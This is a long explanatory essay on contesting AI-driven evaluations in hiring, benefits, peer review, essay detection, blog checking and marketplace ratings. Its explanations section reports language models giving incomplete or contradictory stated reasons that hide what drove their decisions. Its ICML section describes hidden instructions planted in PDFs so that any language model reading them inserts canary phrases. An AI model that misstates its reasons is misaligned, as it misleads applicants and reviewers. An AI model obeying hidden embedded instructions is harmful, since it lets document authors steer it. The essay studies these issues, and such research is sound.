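All these grounds let people challenge a decision only by the decision-maker's own standards. The makers of the Holocaust documentary that lost its federal grant needed to challenge the standard itself, so these grounds would not have helped them. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions for ethical reasons, but leave those reasons to other researchers.

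### Advice that fails when people follow it

Employers and public agencies can easily have a language model write the explanation for a refusal. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested whether people could use such explanations to get a different result. The test covered seven sets of rules, including four that control access to software and computing resources and three that follow American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. Arunkumar invented 420 denials and had 20 language models write 141,750 explanations in total. Because the rules were exact, a program could work out which changes would reverse each denial.

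In one case, a family applied for public housing. Its assets were over the $100,000 limit and it owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, correctly explained that the assets were too high but did not mention the home. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar counted an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the denial. When a denial had several possible reasons, the five commercial models' explanations passed this test 92% to 99% of the time, while those from the smallest open models passed 23% to 70% of the time. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were at least four independent reasons. Whether an explanation gave a true reason barely predicted whether it was useful in these cases.

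The test is generous because an explanation can pass by citing the right facts without saying how to change them. Arunkumar therefore also applied the advice exactly as written. When 13 models addressed their explanations to the applicant, the advice worked only 8% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. Most of the 13 were small, and this second test did not include the strongest commercial models.

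Asking the weaker models for every rule behind a denial raised their success rate by 14 to 61 percentage points on the more generous test. Arunkumar recommends working out the reasons from the rules, which a benefits agency can do. An employer that asks a model for a score out of 100 has no exact rules to consult, so it would have to check its advice by changing the résumé and scoring it again.

Advice cannot help applicants whose denial depends on something they cannot change, such as citizenship. In the three benefit systems, 45% to 86% of the possible denials with several reasons were of this kind. These percentages count combinations of facts, not real applicants. A truthful explanation would at least spare people in this position a hopeless second application.

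### Reasons that don't match the decision

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls a model's explanation of its own output incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. American lending rules forbid both. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the reasons for refusing credit must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and lenders may not leave out a principal reason.

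Language models often give incomplete explanations. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They changed one attribute of an application at a time and looked for attributes that shifted the decisions but rarely appeared among the stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application linked them to a minority religion. When this change reversed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it gave the applicant's debts as the reason for refusing one and called the same debts manageable in the other.

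Explanations can also be unsound. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), language models had to explain another program's decisions in words, using numbers that showed how each fact had influenced them. In 86% of the cases where the models got the direction of an influence wrong, they presented a fact in the applicant's favor as a reason for the refusal. Some facts sound bad but help the applicant, as having no checking account did in one set of German loan data.

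There is also evidence that models' explanations contain real information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation helped other models predict what it would do with similar inputs. This held for every model tested, and for the best ones, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten open models to edit a text just enough to change their own classification of it. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits looked more reasonable to people but changed the classification less often.

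A reviewer can use a model's stated reasons as clues, but should test them by changing the résumé and scoring it again. The employer should also keep the reasons the model gave when it first scored the résumé. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking a model to explain itself can affect its decision, so an explanation requested weeks later may not apply to the original decision.

### Correcting facts, inferences and scores

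Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026, uses a hiring example to show why applicants need specific reasons. An employer requires twelve months of relevant experience, and its system has recorded four. An applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. Knowing about the four months would let the applicant question the record, the way the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion it drew.

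The record is the easiest part to correct. If payslips show fourteen months of employment, the evaluator should correct the figure and run the evaluation again. Otherwise the score will still be based on the wrong figure.

An inference is harder to correct than a factual error because it may rest on accurate facts. A system might describe an applicant as inexperienced because they have only four months of paid work, ignoring their years of unpaid work on a public database project. No document can prove that "inexperienced" is false, but the evaluator can be required to show what supports the word, consider the unpaid work, and withdraw the description if it no longer fits.

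Nobody can verify a score of 59.5, but the evaluator can recalculate it after correcting a fact or fixing the software. If the applicant still thinks the score is unfair, the useful remedy is for a person to decide without relying on it. This human review matters more under Colorado's law because the law exempts scores from correction. A fixed deadline, like the 30 days in American credit reporting law, suits facts that someone can look up, but a disputed inference also needs a person to judge the arguments.

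### How far people follow a model

Human review helps only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the model for good reasons. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 Americans had four minutes per set of résumés to choose three of five job candidates. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers invented the AI recommendations so they could control the bias in them.

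Without recommendations, participants favored white candidates for high-status jobs about half the time. They did so 75% of the time when the recommendations favored white candidates about 74% of the time, 90% of the time when the recommendations always did, and 9% of the time when the recommendations never did. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them.

The experiment probably overstates how easily a model can lead a recruiter to make a bad decision. Most participants were not professional recruiters, and the qualified candidates were equally good, so following the model did not mean choosing a worse candidate. The experiment is more convincing as evidence about close cases, where a recruiter with many good applicants and little time may unknowingly copy the model's bias.

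*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a system that used both. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the second that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants were as likely to follow one system as the other, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

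Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals followed the advice 55% of the time. With only two applicants to choose from, someone who ignored the advice would agree with it about half the time, so these professionals were not following it blindly. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and the fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

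Research on judges is mixed as well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes one study in which judges followed a risk assessment's recommendation 70% of the time, and other studies in which judges often overrode them. Overriding a recommendation doesn't always improve the decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites research at 15 service companies in which managers who made exceptions more often tended to make worse hires.

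The best evidence for human involvement comes from a Danish job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analyzed 58,765 vacancies for which recruiters could look at AI recommendations before searching a database themselves. Recruiters who did both produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than those produced by recruiters or software alone. The recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, so the vacancies may have differed in other ways, and a fairer list may still leave out the best person. These recruiters also had two advantages that a reviewer who sees only a score and a summary lacks: they could find candidates the software had missed, and the portal hid names and genders from them.

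### What a reviewer needs

A person reviewing the engineer's rejection should have:

- the original résumé and the text that software extracted from it, because a missing line may explain the score
- the full prompt, including the rubric, and the pass mark
- the exact version of the model and its settings, since an update can shift scores
- the original output and any reasons that came with it, because a new run may give a different result
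- the authority to grant an interview
- enough time to read the evidence, including anything the engineer has added

These records take little effort to keep, but they may be impossible to reconstruct later, for example if the vendor has withdrawn the model or the recruiter has closed the chat window. Contestability's comment also recommends that employers record what the reviewer considered at the time of the review. Without that record, an applicant can't tell whether the reviewer reconsidered the application or only looked at the score again.

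The order in which a reviewer reads the evidence probably matters too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that seeing a model's score can anchor a reviewer's judgment. A reviewer could read the résumé and write down a provisional decision before opening the model's output. That would make disagreements with the model easier to notice, and recording the final decision as well would show how often the reviewer changes their mind after seeing the output.

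### Appeals compared with audits

Even excellent reviewers can help only the people whose cases reach them. Employers publish little about appeals against automated rejections, so the best figures come from other fields. KFF, a US health policy research organization, found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of private Medicare plans' refusals to approve treatment in 2023. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. This suggests that many people with a good case never appealed. People probably appeal their strongest cases, though, so the reversal rate can't be applied to all refusals.

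In a hypothetical example, a hiring model wrongly rejects 800 qualified applicants. If 5% of them (40 people) appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed, the employer corrects 24 mistakes, or 3% of the total. At the Medicare rates, appeals would correct about 76, or just under 10%.

An audit can start without waiting for complaints. Suppose the 800 wrongly rejected applicants are among 8,000 rejections, and 5% of the correctly rejected applicants appeal too. The employer then has 400 appeals, which take 200 hours to review at half an hour each. If it instead spent 100 hours auditing 200 random rejections, about 20 would be mistakes, and reviewers who caught 60% would find 12. Both methods correct 12 mistakes per 100 hours of work.

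The audit can correct far more mistakes than appeals if the mistakes share a cause and somebody looks for it. If software that drops the skills section from some résumés caused half of the 800 false rejections, it would account for about six of the 12 mistakes found in the audit. Repairing the software and scoring everyone again could reverse up to 400 false rejections. An employer that looked for patterns in successful appeals could find the same fault and make the same repair. Australian officials could have done this with Robodebt when tribunals ruled against income averaging, but they didn't.

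Appeals are still worth having. An auditor who reads only the résumé won't learn about the engineer's unpaid database work, and an audit of selection rates can't show whether one person's rejection was right. Applicants also seem to want appeals for reasons other than accuracy. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between imaginary hiring systems. The right to have a person review a rejection raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15.6 percentage points, while an independent bias audit raised it by 6.8. Participants valued appeals about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 30%.

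People may value being heard even if they lose. But participants knew only that a review was available, not how often reviews succeeded, so their answers don't show whether appeals correct mistakes. An employer could satisfy applicants with an appeals process that corrected only 3% of its mistakes, which is a good reason to require audits as well.

### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

Employers worry that applicants who know the criteria will game them. This does happen when a model gives points for words that anyone can type. If the engineer is told that SQL was worth five points, the next applicant may add it to a résumé without knowing what it means. But if the engineer responds by learning SQL, the employer gets a better applicant. A short test at the interview can show who knows SQL, and the employer would need one anyway because people exaggerate on résumés.

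The objection is stronger where the subject may be an attacker. Arunkumar points out that listing every reason for refusing access to a computer system helps someone probing its defenses, whereas people refused benefits lose time and money if they learn only one of several reasons. Fraud investigators also have good reason to hide some of their warning signs, but they can still show people the facts on file and let an independent reviewer see the hidden signs.

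Trade secrecy justifies withholding less than vendors tend to claim. Most of the information the engineer needs is about the engineer, such as the extracted résumé, the result for each criterion and the score. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that what-if access could expose proprietary information, but a few tests on one résumé reveal very little about a model. Thousands of applicants could pool their results, so a vendor may reasonably limit the number of tests. If the method itself is disputed, a court or regulator can examine it privately, as European law already allows.

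Cost is a serious objection to reviewing every rejection with equal care. In the invented example, the 400 appeals would take 200 hours and cost $12,000 at $60 an hour, or $1.50 for each rejected applicant. Spending five minutes on each of the 8,000 rejected résumés would take about 667 hours. An employer could offer proper appeals and still save most of the time automation was meant to save. If far more people appealed, the employer could run quick checks first, such as comparing the résumé with the extracted text, and pass the unresolved cases to a person. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that an organization unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. That seems right for jobs and loans, but too strict for a model that helps someone choose which blog posts to read.

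## Evaluations of writing and research

When a journal or conference rejects a paper, the authors usually learn more than a rejected job applicant does. Peer reviewers write reports on the paper's strengths and weaknesses, which the authors can read and often reply to before an editor or committee uses them to decide whether to publish. Language models now write some of these reports and influence others. Teachers also use software to judge whether students wrote their own essays, and anyone can have a model check a stranger's blog post, but students and bloggers can't count on a chance to reply.

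### How closely a model agrees with experts

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes their evaluations. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro the experts' rubric and compared its ratings of 45 papers with those of the experts.

Experts sometimes rated the same paper 30 to 40 points apart on a 100-point scale. The rank correlation between pairs of experts, which compares only how they ordered the papers, was 0.43. GPT-5 Pro's rank correlation with the experts' average rating was 0.52, but an average is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. After correcting for this, the model's agreement with a single expert was an estimated 0.44, about the same as the agreement between two experts.

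The ordinary correlation, which also reflects the distances between ratings, was higher between pairs of experts (0.57) than between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average (0.34). GPT-5 Pro rated papers about 6 points higher than the experts on average, and its ratings were less extreme, so it would be less help in picking out the best and worst papers. It also missed some of the experts' main criticisms. All these figures are rough because there were so few papers, and newer models may do better. An author with a poor rating from either GPT-5 Pro or a single human expert has good reason to want a second opinion.

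### Prestige, region and topic

Language models tend to rate a paper higher if it seems to come from a highly ranked university. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 submissions to the ICLR conference, changing only the details about the author. All nine favored higher-ranked universities, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap. For accepted papers, it gave the higher rating to the higher-ranked university in 25% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 7%, with ties in the rest. One of its reviews said that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

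The ratings that models print can hide part of this preference, because a model assigns a probability to every possible rating but prints only the most likely one. Ministral 8B printed the same rating for both universities in about 94% of comparisons of accepted papers. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by probability, the stronger university had the higher average 69% of the time and the weaker one 27%. These percentages include leads as small as a hundredth of a point, so they don't show that the hidden preference is large.

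A bigger audit of a single model found small effects. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal. They attributed each paper to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious universities in the same states. Attributing a paper to a less prestigious university lowered the model's quality scores by about 1% when it acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. It also raised the rate at which the model recommended rejection by half a percentage point, though this result was only just statistically significant. The gap between women's and men's rejection rates was 1.6 percentage points less favorable to women at the less prestigious universities than at the famous ones, and this difference remained significant after a correction for the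 number of tests.

All ten papers had already passed peer review at a selective journal, so there was little reason to reject any of them. The same small penalty could change more decisions among papers near the acceptance threshold.

Howell and colleagues recommend hiding authors' identities from the model. Deleting the names may not be enough, because GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of the ten papers. Earlier versions or news coverage of those papers had been in its training data, and it stopped recognizing them only after the researchers reworded the titles and abstracts.

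A funder that uses a model to assess scholars can't hide their careers from it. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, had four small or older models score invented candidates out of 10 for scholarships, jobs, loans and grants. Candidates who had published in *Nature* scored 1.94 points higher than identical candidates who had published in a little-known journal, which Leyva-Vázquez edits. Candidates from MIT scored 0.34 points higher than those from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Some of the *Nature* effect is probably fair, since a *Nature* paper has passed strict review, but there is no obvious reason it should help someone get a business loan. In a separate test, a prestigious university added 0.19 points to a candidate's score, and a university in the United States added 0.13 points compared with one in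 Mexico or Ecuador.

Models don't always favor people from rich countries. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. Three large commercial models favored people from the Global South, mostly poorer countries, while two small open models favored people from the Global North. This is only indirect evidence about peer review, because the models were choosing whom to help, not judging anyone's work.

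An article's topic can also affect the score a model gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open models score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells and lower scores to surveys and research on patients or students. The virus papers may have been better, but Gemma 3 27B ranked topics differently, for example by scoring machine learning relatively highly. Since the two models disagreed systematically about the same articles, at least one must be biased. A nursing researcher with a low score could not detect such a bias from their own paper, just as a job applicant can't detect group bias from one rejection.

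### Telling authors and letting them refuse

The machine learning conference ICML offers the clearest choice by letting authors insist on reviewers who don't use language models. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), the organizers explain that they wanted to respect authors who object to models reading their papers without driving away reviewers who depend on models. Reviewers never learn which option authors chose, so they can't penalize authors for refusing. But authors who allow models don't learn which reviewers had permission to use them.

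The conference also ran an experiment on the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed language models, randomly moving a tenth of them to reviewers who could not use any. Kim and colleagues report that ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others, with almost identical average scores. Allowing models therefore made little difference to authors on average. Models could still have helped some papers and hurt others, with the effects canceling out in the average, as they did when researchers changed the names on résumés.

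Refusing the use of language models gave authors less protection than promised. In the conference's survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted breaking it. At that rate, a paper with four such reviewers had about a 64% chance that at least one used a model, if they acted independently. Some area chairs, who oversee reviewers and recommend decisions, also used models. ICML's instructions forbade them to use generative AI "in any form", although Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 had used a language model, most often to polish their writing or combine the reviewers' views.

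*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers enforced the ban. In each PDF, they hid an instruction that a language model would read but a person would not see. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, chosen at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The organizers found both phrases in 795 reviews under the ban, checked each case by hand and deleted the reviews. They also rejected 497 papers by reviewers who had broken the rule, which presumably punished some innocent co-authors. The post describes no appeal, but the evidence was unusually strong, since the organizers calculated about a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review.

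AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, told authors about its AI reviews but apparently gave them no choice. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review for the 2026 meeting received one clearly labeled AI review and at least two reviews by people. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and cost less than $1. The researchers tested the system on 783 errors they had planted in published papers. It found 64%, compared with 43% for a single request to a model.

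AAAI's survey drew 5,834 responses, and 54% of those asked about the AI reviews found them useful, while 20% did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews better than human reviews at finding technical errors but worse at separating major problems from minor ones. They also rated the AI reviews more likely to contain technical errors themselves. Only 14% of the reviewers and committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The respondents were volunteers, so enthusiasts and critics may both be overrepresented.

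Authors could answer the AI review only if their paper reached the second phase. Committee members could already use it in the first phase, when deciding which papers to drop, so a mistake in the AI review could contribute to a rejection before the authors could point it out. Letting authors reply before the first-phase decisions would fix this but would make the process longer.

Kim and colleagues also compared the rules of other conferences and journals for 2025 and 2026:

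- CVPR and ECCV, two computer vision conferences, ban reviewers from using language models.
- *Nature*, *PNAS* and conferences run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) allow help with wording only.
- NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, also let reviewers use models in 2025 to understand background concepts.
- ICLR doesn't rule out particular uses, but reviewers must disclose any use, even cosmetic.

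Many venues, including ACM's, don't require disclosure of model use, so authors may never learn that a model polished a review or did more. Some funders are more open. ARPA-H, for example, gave applicants advance notice.

A right to reply is still the main form of recourse. Journals often consider appeals against a rejection, but conferences have fixed dates and mostly rely on replies before the decision. An author who suspects that a reviewer broke the rules on language models can report it under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*. A complaint about the content of a review may be easier to prove, because ICML holds reviewers responsible for everything they submit. If a review cites a paper that doesn't exist, the author can show the error without showing who or what wrote the review.

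### Unpublished papers and confidentiality

A conference reviewer who pastes an unpublished paper into a chatbot sends a copy to the company that runs it. Depending on the account and its settings, the company may store the paper, let staff read it, or use it to train later models. The authors gave the paper to the conference in confidence, but have no agreement with the chatbot company and no practical way to get the copy back.

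ICML reviewers who had permission to use language models could use only "privacy-compliant" ones: services that don't train on users' data and limit how long they keep it, or models that reviewers run themselves. The organizers admit in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that they can't realistically enforce this rule. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, only 16% of reviewers' answers about the kind of account they had used mentioned a company or university license, which is more likely to come with such privacy guarantees. Others may have switched off training in their personal accounts, but nobody checked whether they had.

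Confidentiality rules differ as much as rules on use. ACM conferences forbid reviewers to give a paper's content to any language model, while *Nature* allows it if the tool is secure and not public. A conference can also run the model itself, as AAAI did with credits donated by OpenAI. It can then negotiate terms with the provider and keep a log, but the provider receives every submitted paper.

The risk of sharing a submission with a chatbot depends on what it contains. Many machine learning researchers post their papers online before a conference reviews them, so a chatbot company learns little that it couldn't download. A grant application can contain a year's worth of unpublished ideas, so the applicants have much more to lose.

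### Software that accuses writers of using AI

AI-text detectors, such as GPTZero and Pangram, estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A student can face a cheating charge because of a false positive, where a detector labels human writing as AI.

A low false-positive rate can still produce many false accusations, because most schools check far more honest essays than dishonest ones. Let *b* be the share of essays that AI wrote, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human essays that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged essays that people wrote is then

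(1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bs*].

Suppose a university runs 20,000 essays through an AI detector and accuses the writer of every essay it flags. The detector flags 95% of the essays AI wrote and 1% of the rest. If AI wrote 10% of the essays, the detector flags 1,900 AI essays and 180 honest ones, so about 9% of the accusations are false. If AI wrote only 1% of them, the detector, with the same error rates, flags 190 AI essays and 198 honest ones, so more than half of the accusations are false.

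The risk also builds up over a degree. If errors are independent, a student who writes 40 honest essays has a 33% chance of at least one false accusation at a 1% rate. The errors may not be independent, since a student whose ordinary style resembles a model's could be flagged repeatedly. At a rate of 0.01%, the risk over 40 essays is 0.4%, and the university would wrongly flag about two of its 18,000 honest essays.

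The latest detectors seem to have false-positive rates well below 1% on text written without any AI help. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found near-zero rates when leading language models acted as detectors. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 200 human texts through Pangram and GPTZero, and neither flagged any. With only 200 texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so that test alone could not reassure a large university. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's false positives became about ten times as common when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results. A school that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating therefore loses much of the accuracy that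 the vendor advertises.

Detectors have most of their remaining trouble with writing that a person drafted and a model lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts of research papers from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed. Neither flagged any of the originals. After a language model lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether these are errors depends on the school's rules. If students may use AI to fix their grammar, flagging the result treats permitted editing as misconduct. Fewer than 4% of AI rewrites remained detectable after the researchers disguised them as human writing, so a student determined to cheat could escape detection more easily than an honest student who used a model to tidy up a draft.

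A second detector gives some protection, though less than two independent checks would. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labeled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI. This disagreement makes a single detector's result a weak basis for punishment, even though the study can't show which detector was right.

Two widely reported cases from 2023 show how students can contest accusations of using AI. At Texas A&M University–Commerce, an instructor pasted students' papers into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them and withheld grades when the answer was yes. ChatGPT had no reliable way to identify text it had generated. Students produced saved drafts, and the university cleared several of them and let others write a new assignment. At the University of California, Davis, an instructor failed a student's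 history exam after GPTZero flagged the answers. The student denied using AI, and the university dropped the case. Detectors have improved greatly since 2023, and cases that end well for the student are probably more likely to reach the news.

In Texas, students could use their drafts as evidence because the drafts showed how the papers were written, which no detector can determine. A student accused solely on the basis of a score has nothing specific to rebut. ICML's organizers avoided this problem by relying on hidden phrases that anyone could look for in the review. Similarly, a teacher could ask a student to explain the essay in person, which tests what the course is meant to teach without relying on a detector.

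### RoastMyPost and public evaluations of blog posts

Bloggers publish without peer review, so a language model may be the only systematic check on their writing. In December 2025 the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, released RoastMyPost, a free tool that uses language models to check blog posts. QURI's founder, Ozzie Gooen, also proposed the Evaluation Consent Policies that invite criticism of charitable projects.

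Gooen's *Announcing RoastMyPost* (2025) describes a tool that lets users choose among separate checks of a post's facts, logic, arithmetic, spelling, links and forecasts. The fact check looks up claims with Perplexity, an AI search service, then judges them. Another check, the "EA Epistemic Auditor", comments on the whole post and gives it a numerical grade. Users can also write their own checks, so the checks vary in quality.

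Anyone can submit a post, whether or not they wrote it, by pasting its text or entering the address of a public web page. They can keep the document private or make it public, and Gooen hopes that readers will look up public evaluations before deciding whether to read a post. QURI's team can still see private documents, which also pass through outside companies, including Anthropic and Perplexity, so submitting a confidential draft carries some risk.

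Gooen writes that the tool's false-positive rate is "significant" and that its results are not reliable enough to treat as publicly authoritative. One early user reported that the fact check wrongly put the number of farmed chickens above the number of farmed shrimp, an error Gooen thought came from confusing the number killed with the number alive. The logic check also flagged a sentence as an unsupported generalization although most of the post supported it, and flagged a view that the user had described only to reject it. Some of these mistakes probably occur because the tool splits posts into pieces and checks each one separately.

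An author polishing a draft can ignore a few false alarms, but they matter more when a stranger publishes the results. If a post makes 60 correct claims and the fact check wrongly disputes 3% of them, readers will see about two errors that don't exist, and those who trust the tool may stop reading. The base-rate problem is the same as with honest essays, because a larger share of the flags are false when the author is more careful.

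Authors can report bad results through GitHub, a website for software projects, or by emailing Gooen. Gooen answered the early user within days and promised to make the logic check less aggressive. That is faster than most appeals in this field, but it depends on one person's attention. The announcement doesn't mention notifying authors when someone else submits their post, or removing an evaluation at their request. An author who finds a mistaken evaluation can publish a rebuttal or resubmit the post in the hope of a better result.

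The Unjournal handles this better by guaranteeing authors two weeks to respond before it releases an evaluation (*Policies/issues discussion*). Klotzbücher and colleagues count 16 formal replies to 57 evaluations. Two weeks would be too long for RoastMyPost, whose checks take a few minutes, and it may not have an author's contact details. But with little effort it could display the author's reply next to a public evaluation and let the author request a new run after correcting a mistake.

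## Reputation systems and ratings of companies

Online marketplaces have spent thirty years working out how much power sellers should have over their own ratings. eBay introduced ratings in 1996 and let buyers and sellers rate each other publicly, but many dissatisfied buyers kept quiet. eBay's attempts to fix this, and research on Airbnb, Amazon and hotels, provide the best evidence on which kinds of recourse improve an evaluation and which distort it.

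### Retaliation on eBay

Until 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared immediately. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 sales from seven countries. Sellers usually waited for the buyer to rate first. When the seller rated second, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.88, compared with 0.35 when the buyer rated second. Half of the sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own did so within about 18 hours.

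eBay also let the two sides agree to withdraw their ratings, which gave sellers another reason to retaliate. A seller who received a negative rating could leave one in return and then offer to withdraw both. If the buyer accepted, the complaint no longer counted against the seller.

Buyers who expected sellers to retaliate against a bad rating often left no rating. Dellarocas and Wood, in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, treated missing ratings as evidence and estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. In an American sample collected by Bolton and colleagues, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were negative, neutral or later withdrawn. Fear can't explain the whole gap, since a mildly dissatisfied buyer may not bother to complain.

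In 2007 eBay let buyers add ratings from 1 to 5 for things such as the accuracy of the description. Sellers saw only averages, and only after at least ten ratings, so they could not easily tell who had criticized them. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest possible anonymous rating also gave the seller a positive public rating for the same sale.

Sellers can retaliate against people who rate them publicly. In *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) found that electronics sellers gave buyers a negative or neutral rating 37% of the time after receiving one, compared with 0.04% of the time after receiving a positive rating.

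eBay barred sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings in May 2008. Complaining had become safer, so one might expect more complaints, but buyers' negative ratings fell by half. Low anonymous ratings fell by 19% and formal disputes by 17%. The drop in disputes is the most convincing sign that service improved, because a buyer who wants a refund has a reason to open a dispute whatever the rules on ratings. But the study compares one company before and after the change, and eBay changed other things in 2008 too.

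Researchers disagree about why service improved. Hui and colleagues attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or selling less, and the rest to sellers trying harder. Klein and colleagues had earlier credited better behavior alone because they found no significant rise in the number of sellers leaving. Hui and colleagues reply that the earlier study sampled established sellers, who rarely leave, and ignored bad sellers who stayed but sold less. Both explanations suggest that the threat of retaliation had been protecting bad sellers.

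Some buyers still feared retaliation after the reform. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) reports that in October 2011, American buyers left negative ratings for 0.39% of 44 million transactions but formally disputed 1%. The likely reason for the gap is that a seller could still harass or sue a critic. The Smith School of Business (2008) described the same fear among patients who want to review their doctors.

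### One-sided and simultaneous ratings

Bolton and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a laboratory experiment. Participants traded over 60 rounds, and after the buyer paid, the seller chose how much of the promised quality to deliver. In one version, buyers and sellers rated each other openly, as on the old eBay. In another, neither saw the other's rating until both had submitted one or the deadline had passed. A third version kept the open ratings and added a rating that only the buyer could give.

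A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality with open ratings, and about an 80% chance with either one-sided or simultaneous ratings. At a given price, sellers delivered about 20 percentage points more quality when buyers had the one-sided rating than with open ratings. Simultaneous ratings raised quality by about 9 points, which could have been chance.

Airbnb tested simultaneous reviews on its hosts and guests. Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that guests became 12% more likely to include negative text in a review and hosts 17% more likely. Guests also gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, because they could no longer punish a host for a bad review. But guests' average rating fell by only 0.25%. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) found in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* that the change did not help weed out bad hosts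 or guests.

The Airbnb result is a check on the laboratory one. Hiding reviews until both sides have written them prevents retaliation in the review itself, but it can't remove politeness or guilt. On Upwork, a freelance marketplace, 80.7% of ratings were between 4.75 and 5 stars by 2014. Holtz and Fradkin explain that clients felt bad about harming a freelancer's career, and that private ratings did not rise in the same way.

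One-sided rating systems can also collect fewer ratings, because sellers can't offer buyers a rating in return. Bolton and colleagues found that about 70% of eBay's traders left ratings. Sellers on Amazon's German site, where only buyers' ratings are public, reported getting one for about 41% of sales.

### Fake reviews and early ratings

Sellers who can't silence critics can try to outweigh the criticism by buying positive reviews. For *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers bought such reviews, and tracked about 1,500 products. After a seller started buying reviews, a product's average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and its number of new reviews nearly doubled.

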